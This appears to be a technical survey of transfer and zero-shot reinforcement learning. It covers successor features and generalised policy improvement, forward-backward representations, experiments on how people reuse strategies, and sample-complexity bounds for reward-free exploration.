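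The experiments compared SF agents with standard Q-learning, which started afresh on each task, and with a version of Q-learning that reused old policies without SFs. The SF agents' average return was more than twice that of the policy-reuse method, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. Some SF agents received features that described the rewards exactly, while others learned their features from data that Q-learning had collected on the first 20 tasks. Those with learned features reached good performance sooner, perhaps because their features were active in more of the space and so gave the learner more frequent signals.

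To separate the effect of GPI from that of the features, the researchers also ran the agent without GPI. Without GPI, it still did better than the policy-reuse method at first, but the two later reached the same level. With GPI, the agent stayed ahead throughout. Irrelevant features and random noise in the features lowered performance, but gradually.

The second test used a simulated robot arm with two joints and twelve possible target positions. The agent trained on four targets, with 200,000 steps for each. While it practised one target, its performance also improved on all the others, including the eight it never practised. This required less generalisation than it might seem, because each of the agent's twelve features measured the distance to one of the twelve targets. The agent therefore had predictions about the eight unpractised targets from the start and lacked only policies specialised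 for them.

### One network for many policies

A list of SFs has the weakness of a list of general value functions, because what the agent learns about one policy does not carry over to similar ones. Borsa and colleagues addressed this with universal successor features approximators (USFAs), which apply the idea of a UVFA to SFs. A single network ψ(s, a, z) takes a description z of a policy and returns that policy's SFs. The description is simply the weights of the task for which the policy is optimal. The value of policy z on task w is then

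Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

In a UVFA, the goal determines both how the agent behaves and how it scores the result. A USFA separates the two, so it can estimate, for example, how much coffee the agent would get if it behaved as if it only wanted food. For a new task w, the agent can apply GPI to any set of policies. If the set contains only the policy z = w, the agent behaves like a UVFA and relies on the network to generalise. If it contains only the policies for the training tasks, the agent does ordinary GPI with SFs.

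Borsa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traveller in a new city. One known place has the best coffee and no food, and another has the best food and no coffee. Five other places offer both in various proportions, but finding them carries a small penalty. On a day when coffee and food matter equally, the best mixed place is worth 1 and either known place about 0.71. An agent trained only on "just coffee" and "just food" never searches for the mixed places. Both of its old policies would return to a familiar place after the search, so the agent predicts that searching would only lose reward. GPI guarantees that the agent does at least as well as its old policies, but here it does no better. A USFA that also used five randomly chosen mixtures of preferences quickly came close to the best possible result.

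The larger experiment used a simulated 3D room, seen in first person, where agents collected televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agents trained on four tasks, each of which rewarded one type of object. They were then tested on new combinations of these tasks, including some that penalized certain objects, although the agents had never encountered penalties in training. All the agents did fairly well, and the USFAs clearly outperformed ordinary UVFAs.

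Among the USFAs, GPI over the four training policies worked better than using the network's policy specialised to the new task. Adding the specialised policy to the other four sometimes made the agent perform worse, especially when there were penalties. This can happen because a policy description closer to the new task reduces the bound's distance term, but the network's predictions for an unfamiliar policy may be less accurate, which increases the error term. When Borsa and colleagues trained the network on a wider spread of policies, the specialised policy performed nearly as well as GPI over the training policies.

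Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, compute the set of all feature totals that a policy could achieve, instead of keeping a list of policies. For an agent starting in room A of the corridor, that set is a triangle whose corners give the time in each room: (2, 0, 0) for staying in A, (1, 1, 0) for stopping in B and (1, 0.5, 0.5) for going on to C. Every other way of behaving gives a mixture of these three, so a corner gives the best value for any reward on the rooms. An agent that has the triangle can therefore find the optimal policy for any such reward. However, the exact method requires an accurate model of the world to begin with and, as Brantley and colleagues acknowledge, does not scale to large, unknown environments.

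### What the stored predictions keep

Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as a compiled version of the transition probabilities, in which long-run totals replace the individual transitions. A complete and exact table still contains the individual transitions in a less convenient form, so in the terms used earlier, it has the content of a world model in a different encoding. Suppose we know that an agent that stays in A for one step and then always goes right will spend discounted times of (1.5, 0.25, 0.25) in the three rooms. Subtracting the present step in A leaves (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and dividing by the discount of 0.5 gives (1, 0.5, 0.5). That is the row for room A, so staying in A must lead to A. The same calculation works for any action in any state, including actions the policy never takes, provided the table has a column for every state.

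With a shorter list of features, this is no longer true in general. If the only feature is "in C", the agent in the corridor stores a single number for each state and action, the discounted time it will spend in C. It does not record which rooms it passes through on the way. If the features are the three rooms and a fair coin sets the lamp, the two states of each room have identical SFs, so the SFs do not show whether the lamp is on. An SF agent therefore keeps only the long-run total of each chosen feature under each stored policy. These totals are enough to evaluate those policies exactly for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and GPI can use them to produce some policies that the agent has not stored.

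### Rewards outside the features

Suppose the designer gives the corridor agent two features, "in B" and "lamp on", and the task is "be in B while the lamp is on". No weighted sum of the two features gives this reward. Any weight on "lamp on" also rewards the agent when it is in A and the lamp is on, and any weight on "in B" also rewards it when the lamp is off. A weight of 1/3 on each feature gives the smallest worst-case error, but the reward is still wrong by 1/3 in several states. The agent can predict how long it will be in B and how long the lamp will be on, but not how often both will be true at once.

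*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extended the earlier bound to rewards of this kind. The agent acts on the closest reward that its features can express, and the bound gains a term for the largest gap between that reward and the true one. With γ = 0.5, a gap of 1/3 adds 4/3 to the possible loss, which is close to the best policy's total value of 1.5 when starting in B with the lamp on. In this example the agent still behaves correctly, because the approximate reward also happens to favour going to B and staying there, but it misjudges what it will earn.

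The 2018 paper also shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as the features. Each SF is then the value of one old policy on one old task, and new tasks have to be weighted sums of old ones. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this dependence on the span of the features "the curse of φ". Learning good features before any reward is known is the main problem for zero-shot methods.

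### When the world changes

SFs separate the reward from everything else, but they combine the transition probabilities with the policy. Suppose someone locks the door between B and C, so that "right" in B now leaves the agent where it is. After a few attempts in B, the agent corrects row B of its table from (0, 1, 1) to nearly (0, 2, 0). Row A is still (1, 0.5, 0.5), because the agent updates a row only when it leaves that state. If the reward in C is 1, the agent still values room A at 0.5, although the true value is now 0. An agent with a one-step model would change one entry and plan again.

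Stored totals can similarly mislead an agent when only the reward changes, if the change makes a different action best in a later state. The totals for earlier states are still correct for the old policy, but that policy is no longer the best available. GPI corrects this only if some stored policy leads towards the new reward.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend the method to changes in the transition probabilities. They assume that every environment the agent may meet is a mixture of known patterns of movement, and that the agent receives the mixture's proportions along with the reward weights. Their transfer bound has extra terms that grow with the mismatch between the old and new environments and vanish when the two are the same. On new combinations of reward and dynamics in a grid world, the method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, against 86.7%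 for a USFA. The designer must foresee the kinds of change the agent will meet, much as rewards must be expressible in terms of the chosen features. Even then, the predictions the agent carries over from another environment are exact only for the first step.

### Tests on people

Psychologists can test whether people store predictions of this kind by comparing how they respond to changed rewards and to changed transitions. In one experiment, 58 people learned two three-step sequences of pictures that ended in different rewards. They then saw only the later parts again, with either the two rewards or the two connections to them swapped, and said which starting picture they now preferred.

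Either swap reverses which start is better. Someone who stored only values would miss both swaps, and someone who planned with a one-step model would catch both equally well. Someone who relied on a successor representation would notice the swapped rewards but not the swapped connections. The participants adjusted to both, but more to the swapped rewards, and they took longer to answer after the connections were swapped. A mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning fitted their answers better than either alone.

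The researchers then ruled out the possibility that people simply find connections harder to learn than rewards. In a second experiment, people chose their own routes through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large new reward made a different choice best at the second stage. Predictions tied to the old policy fail after this change, even though it is a change in reward. People adapted to the new reward about as poorly as to a changed connection.

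Other experiments test whether people use GPI. Tomov and colleagues (2021) found that people tended to solve new tasks by reusing solutions to earlier ones, though a minority behaved more like a UVFA. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 38 people in a brain scanner, in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*. Participants saw the day's prices for three kinds of gem, then chose one of four cities, each with different numbers of each gem. The gem counts acted as features and the prices as weights. During training, two of the cities were always best. In the test, new prices made the other two best.

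People still chose one of the two cities that had won in training on 69% of test trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they were not just repeating a habit. GPI over the training policies predicts this pattern, whereas a planner with full knowledge of the gem counts would have switched cities. But reuse lost little reward in this game. The gem counts and prices imply that always picking the better familiar city would earn an average of 165 per trial over the four test tasks, compared with 180 for perfect play. People who remembered the other cities' gems less accurately also chose the familiar cities more often, so part of the effect may come from forgetting.

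The scans showed activity related to the reused choices in visual and prefrontal areas, and people with a stronger signal in the visual areas reused old solutions more. According to the theory, people should compare those solutions using features, but Hall-McMaster and colleagues found no sign of these features. The game also gave the reward after a single choice, so it tested how people select among old policies but not whether they predict features many steps ahead.

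## Zero-shot methods: learning the features and prompting with a reward

With successor features, the designer chooses the features, which define the family of tasks. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent must learn the features itself. It first trains on recorded transitions without rewards. When someone later specifies a reward, it must return a good policy without further training or planning. Many researchers call such an agent a behavioural foundation model, because users can prompt it with a reward, a goal or a demonstration, much as they prompt a language model with text.

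Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that zero-shot RL would be easy with unlimited computation. The agent could list every possible reward to some precision and learn a policy for each. Practical methods have to exploit what those policies have in common, and most do this by predicting where the agent will spend its time under each policy.

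### Two networks and a task vector

Dayan's successor representation has a column for every state, which makes no sense for a robot whose position varies continuously. The successor measure therefore assigns time to sets of states:

M(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in X after t steps)

The successor measure is the expected discounted time the agent spends in the set X if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. In the three-room corridor with γ = 0.5 and no lamp, an agent that starts in A and always goes right has a successor measure of 1 for the set {A} and 1 for the set {B, C}. As with Dayan's table, weighting these times by the rewards gives the policy's value.

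Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate the successor measures of a whole family of policies with two networks, a method they call the forward-backward (FB) representation:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ f(s, a, z) · b(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward network f takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and returns d numbers that describe where the agent will go. The backward network b takes a state and returns d numbers that describe how an agent gets there. ρ(s′) is the share of the recorded data that falls in state s′. The policy for task vector z takes the action with the highest score:

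π_z(s) = the action a that maximises f(s, a, z) · z

When a reward arrives, the agent computes its task vector as an average over recorded states:

z = average of r(s) × b(s)

Each state contributes its backward vector to z in proportion to its reward. If the task is to reach a single state g, the agent can set z = b(g), and it can subtract the backward vectors of any states it should avoid.

If the factorisation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal. The value of π_z for the reward r is M times r, summed over states. Substituting the factorised form of M turns this sum into f(s, a, z) · z, the score that π_z maximises when choosing an action. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own values, which satisfies the Bellman optimality equation.

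In the corridor, three dimensions are enough for any reward that depends only on the room. Suppose the data cover the rooms equally. Let b be (1, 0, 0) in A, (0, 1, 0) in B and (0, 0, 1) in C, and let f be three times the discounted time in each room. A reward of 1 in B gives z = (0, 1/3, 0). If an agent in A goes right and then stays in B, its discounted times in the three rooms are (1, 1, 0), so f is (3, 3, 0) and the score is 1. If it waits one step first, the times are (1.5, 0.5, 0) and the score is 0.5. The agent goes right because that score is higher. Both scores equal the true values.

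### Training without rewards

To train the networks, the algorithm draws a recorded step from s to s₁ under action a, an unrelated recorded state s′ and a random task vector z. It then reduces this loss:

average of [ f(s, a, z) · b(s′) − γ f(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) · b(s′) ]² − 2 × average of f(s, a, z) · b(s)

The squared term makes the predicted time in s′ match the discounted prediction from the next state. With this term alone, networks that always returned zero would achieve a perfect loss. The other term prevents this by raising the score of the current state, since the agent spends the present step there. For stability, the prediction from the next state comes from slowly updated copies of the networks. An auxiliary loss keeps the entries of b from duplicating one another.

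Touati and Ollivier first tested FB on reaching goals in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in *Ms. Pac-Man*. With enough dimensions, it matched goal-conditioned versions of deep Q-learning. It also performed tasks that a trained goal-reaching agent can't, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden areas, or going to the nearer of two equally good targets. FB does not solve exploration, and guarantees for collecting suitable data come from the theory of reward-free exploration.

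### How FB relates to successor features

FB learns features and their successor features at the same time. When the entries of b are uncorrelated and equally scaled, f contains exactly the successor features of b. If the designer fixes b in advance and trains only f, the method behaves much like the universal successor features described in the last section.

An ordinary successor-feature method needs a separate criterion for choosing its features, because features that are zero everywhere would satisfy its equations as well as useful ones. FB instead learns its features by training its networks to reproduce the successor measures, which zero features can't do.

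Touati and Ollivier's guarantee also covers approximate solutions. If the factorisation is wrong by at most ε on average, measured relative to the data, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε / (1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.3. How small the error can be depends on the number of dimensions.

### What a limited number of dimensions keeps

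Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact FB representation for every reward needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. In the corridor with the lamp, that means 6 × 2 = 12 dimensions. A continuous world requires infinitely many, so no real network can be exact there. Zheng and colleagues also show that with any fewer dimensions than the minimum, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values.

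A designer who knows which parts of the state can affect the reward can use fewer dimensions. Touati and Ollivier show that b can take only those parts as input, while f still takes the whole state. If the reward depends only on the room, the corridor needs three dimensions instead of 12. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, b received only the position of the player's character, and f received the screen.

If nobody narrows the task family in advance, compressing the representation narrows it. Suppose the corridor agent's representation has two dimensions and training gives rooms B and C the same backward vector. A reward of 1 in B then produces the same task vector as a reward of 1 in C, so the agent behaves the same way for both. A reward of 1 in B and −1 in C produces a task vector of zero, so the agent acts as if there were no reward.

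Touati and Ollivier saw this blurring in a four-room grid. With 25 dimensions, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, and its map of values was visibly blurrier than with 75. They argue that using few dimensions favours rewards that vary smoothly over long distances.

The choice of features matters as much as their number. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier give the example of a ring of n states in which the agent can move either way. Giving each state its own feature takes n features, but two are enough for reaching any state: the cosine and sine of the state's angle. With these two features, a reward at one goal becomes a smooth hump centred on that goal, and the agent takes the shorter route to it. The same features are useless for a reward that alternates between 1 and −1 around a ring of, say, twelve states, because that reward is uncorrelated with both. The features therefore contain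 an implicit prior over tasks, which favours reaching goals over rewards with fine patterns.

Compression also affects what the agent knows about its world. An exact successor measure, like Dayan's table, still contains the one-step transition probabilities, but a compressed one keeps mainly slow, large-scale patterns of movement. Touati and colleagues explain why these patterns compress better than single steps. In a physical system the next state is almost the same as the present one, so a one-step model has to distinguish every state from its neighbours. Over many steps, different starting points lead to increasingly similar distributions over future states, which a few numbers can summarise.

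### Which features suit an unknown reward

Features based on the Laplacian make the preference for slow patterns explicit. They take similar values in states that follow one another, while remaining uncorrelated with each other over the data as a whole. On the ring, the first two are the sine and cosine. Formally, Δ = I − γP, where P holds the transition probabilities of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. The Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ* with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenfunction is a pattern over states that an operator rescales without changing its shape, and Δ* is the same operator for the process run backwards in time.)

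For years the case for these features rested on plausibility and experiments. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, instead derived the features that give the best expected performance on three kinds of random task:

- reaching a randomly chosen goal;
- collecting random rewards that exist in every state;
- collecting a few rewards of random sign and size, scattered over random states.

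The best features are the same for all three. In a deterministic world with γ close to 1, they are the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues, where Δ⁻¹ is the successor table of the reference policy. They match the Laplacian features if the process looks the same forwards and backwards in time, but in general they differ. They also differ from the features FB learns, though Ollivier thinks the Laplacian and FB features are both close enough to the best ones to explain their good results.

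According to Ollivier, the best features for worlds with chance events are the reward patterns that give the largest advantages relative to their size. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the reference policy's average action, so these are the patterns that the choice of action influences most.

Under this criterion, the features keep what the agent needs to choose its actions and discard what it needs only to predict its reward, such as whether the coin-flip lamp is on. The theorem requires a reference policy that keeps returning to every state, so suppose the corridor agent can also move left, and suppose the policy ignores the lamp. No action changes how often the lamp is on, so a reward for the lamp alone gives every action zero advantage and requires no feature. A reward for being in B while the lamp is on requires no lamp feature either, because its advantages are exactly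 half those of a reward for being in B.

Ollivier's result assumes a strong penalty for departing from the reference policy, and it is unclear how well the result holds for agents that need to behave very differently from the behavior in their data. Ollivier also leaves open how to learn the best features in practice.

### The first broad test

In 2023, Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test of zero-shot methods. They compared FB with successor features built in ten ways, including random features, autoencoders, models that predict the next state, contrastive learning and the Laplacian. The tests covered 13 tasks in a maze and with three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot), using data from three exploration methods. Most representations had 50 dimensions. Outside the maze, the researchers specified each task with 10,000 states labelled with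 rewards.

The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm, trained on the same recordings with the task's rewards added. FB reached 81% of TD3's performance on average and 85% with the best recordings. Laplacian features came second with 74%, and the other methods were inconsistent.

The maze explains some of the failures. Its state was a pair of coordinates, x and y, so autoencoders and similar methods had nothing to improve. But a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, so it can't single out a goal in the middle of the maze. A representation can therefore describe the state completely and compactly and still be the wrong one for expressing rewards. All the environments were deterministic, so it is unclear how the ranking would change in environments with randomness.

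### Doubts about convergence

Each FB network depends on the policies, which depend on the forward network. Ordinary methods of evaluating a fixed policy converge because every update shrinks the distance between any two estimates by a factor of γ. Zheng and colleagues prove that FB updates, with their circular dependence, lack this property. Training may still converge, but nobody has proved that it does.

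In a test world with three states and three actions, small enough to compute the correct successor measures, FB's estimates were still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues then removed the circularity with one-step FB, which learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. Errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, but the target was easier to learn because the data-collecting policy never changes.

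Across ten groups of benchmark tasks, one-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average, although the abstract reports a 24% improvement. The largest gain was on the four-legged robot, where the average return rose from 246 to 645. The walker's return fell slightly. One step of improvement can still leave the agent with a poor policy if the best policy differs from the old one at many successive decisions.

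### Other ways to learn the features

FB describes each policy by the reward for which it is optimal, which is one source of the circularity. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, describe policies without any reference to rewards. Every successor measure must obey a conservation rule: the time an agent spends in a state has to match the time it starts there plus the discounted flow into it from other states. The rule is a set of linear equations, so every policy's successor measure has the form

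M = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + c

The patterns φ and the offset c depend only on how the world works, and the weights w identify the policy. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a world of two states, where one action switches state and the other stays put. For a given starting point, two numbers describe any policy, the time it spends choosing "stay" in each state. Given a reward, the agent looks for the weights that earn the most reward without implying a negative amount of time anywhere. This requires a small optimisation, whereas FB computes a single average. It is unknown how many patterns a large world requires.

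Another weakness of FB and successor features is that they compare every reward with the same fixed list of features. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, make later features depend on the task vector computed from earlier ones. The agent first computes a coarse task vector z₁. It then computes z₂ with features that take z₁ as an input, and so on through four or eight groups of features. If z₁ shows that the rewards lie in the top-left corner of a maze, the next features can describe that corner in detail. In theory, two groups are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to task vectors.

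In practice the benefit was moderate, with a relative gain of 15% when a simulated arm had to reach precise positions. Better techniques for learning from fixed recordings mattered more, often raising performance from near zero to satisfactory. With both changes, one general agent matched specialised agents on a standard set of movement tasks. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the features' expressive power was not the main obstacle in these environments.

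Another way to encode rewards nonlinearly is to train a network to do it. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes functional reward encoding, in which a transformer takes a sample of states with their rewards and outputs a task vector. The transformer is trained on goal-reaching, linear and randomly generated rewards. This removes the fixed list of features, but the designer's choice of training rewards now determines which tasks are treated as likely.

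Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether the features need to come from successor measures. Learning a successor measure requires predictions about the actions a policy would take, and some of those actions may never occur in the recordings. Their method, RLDP, instead learns features by using the current state and the recorded actions to predict the features of the next few recorded states.

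Used alone, this objective made the features of different states increasingly alike during training, which narrowed the range of rewards they could express. Jajoo and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the features to be uncorrelated and equally scaled, and even a small weight on it prevented the problem. The agent then freezes the features and learns successor features for them. With recordings that covered only a narrow range of behaviour, RLDP beat every method it was compared with on five of six tasks.

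*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) also predicts features instead of raw states, but over the long run and separately for each policy. One encoder represents the current state, and another produces the features used to express tasks. A predictor learns the expected discounted sum of these task features under the policy for a given z, and the agent chooses its actions directly from that prediction. As with FB, the policies are optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned task features.

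Comparing these methods across publications is difficult. The table shows average returns over four tasks per simulated body, where a perfect score is 1,000.

| Comparison by | Method | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | FB | 595 | 586 | 569 |
| | Proto successor measures | 689 | 626 | 619 |
| Jajoo and colleagues | FB | 764 | 377 | 554 |
| | Proto successor measures | 712 | 434 | 546 |
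| | RLDP | 624 | 436 | 613 |
| Zheng and colleagues | FB | 400 | 271 | 246 |
| | TD-JEPA | 316 | 185 | 461 |
| | One-step FB | 379 | 378 | 645 |

FB's score on the cheetah ranges from 271 to 586 across comparisons, a wider spread than most of the differences between methods within any one comparison. The research groups used different numbers of dimensions and different implementations. On the walker's flip task, FB scored 206 in tests by Agarwal and colleagues and 977 in tests by Jajoo and colleagues. None of the newer methods beats FB on every body in every comparison, so no one way of learning features has yet been shown to be the best.

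### Choosing what to practise and reading the prompt

Good features are of little use if the agent trains on the wrong tasks. Most methods train their policies on task vectors drawn at random from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that a random direction usually has little to do with anything the agent can achieve. The paper summarises each policy by its expected feature totals. For a random task, the average variance in return between policies is the total variance of these feature totals divided by d, the number of features. If the number of features grows tenfold without capturing new differences in behaviour, the variance that distinguishes good policies from bad ones becomes ten times smaller.

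To fix this, they take a stretch of recorded behaviour, add up its discounted features, and use the direction of the result as a practice task. This raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several methods and environments. It also makes the prior over tasks narrower and more explicit, since the agent now practises tasks that, judging by the recordings, someone might want done. That suits benchmarks, whose tasks are mostly recognisable movements such as walking and jumping, but the agent would get less practice than before at a task unlike anything in the recordings.

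The agent can also misread its prompt. The usual way to find z is least squares, which makes the reconstructed reward as accurate as possible on average over the recorded states. If only a few states give a high reward, the fit mostly reflects the many states that don't. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove that the resulting loss in value is at most the product of two quantities:

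(difference in where the two policies spend their time) × (largest error in the reconstructed reward)

One policy is optimal for the true reward and the other for the reconstruction. The loss is zero if either quantity is zero, so a wrong reward causes no loss if it leads to the right behaviour. For example, the corridor agent that approximated "be in B while the lamp is on" misjudged its reward but still went to B.

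Tu and colleagues therefore start from the least-squares z and adjust it to widen the gap between the reconstructed rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. A penalty keeps the reconstruction close to the original fit. The networks do not change, so better inference can recover only behaviour that is already among the agent's policies. In one maze with a four-legged robot, success rose from 78% to 89% with FB and from 63% to 83% with *TD-JEPA*. The method improved results on 18 of 20 movement tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, though in one large maze FB's success rate fell from 52% to 46%.

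### Goals beyond rewards, changed worlds and learning on the job

Even an exact FB representation covers only goals that are sums of rewards. Suppose the corridor agent should imitate someone who starts in A and spends a discounted time of 1.5 there and 0.5 in B. This target is halfway between the discounted times for always staying in A, (2, 0, 0), and for going straight to B and staying there, (1, 1, 0). Its total reward is therefore the average of the other two totals, so no reward can make it better than both. FB's policies take the single highest-scoring action in each state, so they would either stay in A or go straight to B. The agent can meet the target by going right from A with probability one third at each step and staying in B once it arrives.

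Soft forward-backward representations, by Bagatella and colleagues (2026), address this problem by learning policies that keep some randomness. They extend the task family to general utility functions, which can depend in any smooth way on how the agent divides its time among states. Examples include imitating a pattern of visits and spreading visits as evenly as possible.

FB also assumes that the world stays the same. If half the corridor recordings come from a time when the door between B and C was locked, and nothing in the state shows whether it was, the networks learn as if the door opened half the time. With a reward of 1 in C, they estimate room B's value at about 0.67, although its true value is 1 with the door open and 0 with it locked. If A also gives a reward of 0.1 per step, an agent in the locked corridor will give up that reward to try a door that never opens.

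Bobrin and colleagues (2026) extended FB to unseen dynamics. An agent facing unseen dynamics needs some evidence about which world it is in, such as the results of its last few actions. The robust successor features described earlier don't require the agent to infer the dynamics, because the designer supplies the mixture of known dynamics. When an agent has to work out the dynamics itself, its tasks vary in both dynamics and reward, and the data must cover both.

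Other work lets the agent improve after receiving its task. The task vector z may be poor because the features can't express the reward or because the recordings miss important states, and further analysis of the same data may not help. Sikchi and colleagues (2025) let the agent act in the environment and adjust z while its policies stay fixed. One version trains a small extra network to correct the error in the reconstructed reward, and another learns from short trial runs. Jajoo and colleagues put the improvement over zero-shot performance at 10% to 40%.

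Sometimes nobody can label recorded states with rewards, and the agent sees a reward only when it acts. Rupf and colleagues (2026) address this case with a method that Tu and colleagues describe as a bandit problem, in which the agent learns about its options by trying them. The agent tracks which reward functions fit what it has seen so far and acts as if the most favourable one were correct. If that guess is too optimistic, the agent corrects it using the rewards it then receives. This takes some experience with each new task, but far less than learning a policy from scratch, because the agent only has to find the right policy among those it already has.

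## Reward-free exploration and the price of preparing for every reward

A zero-shot agent can't pursue rewards in parts of the world missing from its training data, however good its features are. Researchers who study reward-free exploration ask how an agent should gather its own data before it knows the reward, and how much data it needs. In the worst case, preparing for every reward takes about S times as much data as learning one task, where S is the number of states. Some kinds of regularity in the world remove the need for this extra data.

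### Two phases

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, then starts again. In the exploration phase, it runs as many episodes as it chooses and records its states and actions, but sees no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to produce a policy from the recorded data alone.

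Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and is not discounted, so an episode's total reward is at most H. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The agent succeeds if, with high probability, it can use the same data to find an ε-optimal policy for every reward function, even one an adversary designs after exploration. Jin and colleagues had in mind designers who adjust a reward by trial and error and would otherwise have to collect new data after every revision.

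Acting at random is not enough to explore every environment. Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, and one action moves the agent forward one room while the other sends it back to the first. Reaching the last room from the first takes 19 forward moves in a row. If an episode lasts 19 steps, a random agent gets there about once in 524,000 episodes.

### From exploration to a plan

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues designed has four steps:

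1. **Learn to reach each state.** For every state s and every time step h, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. It trains on this reward with EULER, an existing learning algorithm, and keeps all the policies that EULER tries. The agent then changes these policies so that they choose at random once they reach s at step h, which ensures that it tries every action there.
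2. **Mix the policies.** The agent repeatedly picks one of the stored policies at random, follows it for an episode and records what happens.
3. **Estimate the transitions.** For each time step, the estimated probability that action a leads from s to s′ is the number of times it did so in the recordings, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s.
4. **Plan.** When the real reward arrives, the agent combines it with the estimated transitions and solves the Bellman equation.

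In the three-room corridor with a lamp and ten-step episodes, the method's first step uses 6 × 10 = 60 invented rewards. The agent does not need the real reward until the method's fourth step.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) replaced the first two steps with a single loop. The agent keeps an upper bound on how wrong its value estimates could be for any policy or reward. For each state and action, the bound is the uncertainty about the next transition plus the expected bound at the next state, as in a Bellman equation with uncertainty in place of reward. The uncertainty about a transition shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. The agent always takes the action with the highest bound, and stops exploring when the bound at the start of an episode falls below ε/2. The method is close to one that Fiechter proposed in 1994 for learning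 a single task.

### States too rare to matter

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so no agent can collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. Their algorithm needs good data only about significant states, with the threshold

δ = ε / (2SH²)

There are at most S × H combinations of state and step. If a combination is not significant, every policy reaches it with probability below δ, and a bad plan from there on loses at most H in reward. Ignoring all such combinations therefore loses at most S × H × δ × H, which equals ε/2. With 100 states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the threshold δ is 0.000005. The agent can then ignore a state at a given step if every policy would reach it at that step less than once in 200,000 episodes on average.

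This argument depends on the cap on rewards. If a rare state could bring a loss of a million instead of at most 1 per step, ignoring it would no longer be safe.

The estimated transition table can be badly wrong at the rare states. Jin and colleagues prove that it still gives nearly the right expected total reward from the start of an episode, for every policy and every reward function, and this is enough for planning.

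### What every reward costs

The number of episodes depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the episode length H and the permitted error ε. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and covers the case where transition probabilities may differ from one time step to the next. The example has S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the policy may lose at most 1% of the highest conceivable total reward.

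| The agent prepares for | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | H³SA / ε² | 40 million |
| A small class of rewards, fixed in advance | H³SA / ε² + H⁴S²A / ε | 40 million + 4 billion |
| Every reward | H³S²A / ε² | 4 billion |

Theorists call the middle case reward-agnostic exploration, using the phrase more narrowly than in everyday usage. Both entries for it come from an algorithm in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026). The first term is the best possible, and the second is the number of episodes needed to find a policy that covers the world well. In the example, the second term is much larger than the first, so preparing for a small class of rewards takes about as many episodes as preparing for every reward. The second term grows more slowly as ε shrinks, and the two are equal at ε = 0.001. The best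 earlier method had a second term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, or about 256 quadrillion episodes in the example. Ridel and Cohen reduced it by exploring in one continuous run, with an invented reward for each state-action pair that falls as the agent visits that pair more often. Earlier methods restarted a learning algorithm many times and wasted much of the data.

The first algorithm by Jin and colleagues needed a number of episodes with leading term H⁵S²A/ε² to prepare for every reward. Kaufmann and colleagues lowered H⁵ to H⁴, and Ménard and colleagues later lowered it to H³. Jin and colleagues had proved that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes, which left a gap of one factor of H. Ridel and Cohen closed this gap by proving a lower bound of H³S²A/ε² for transitions that vary by time step. The number of episodes needed to prepare for every reward in a tabular environment is now known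 up to constants and logarithmic factors.

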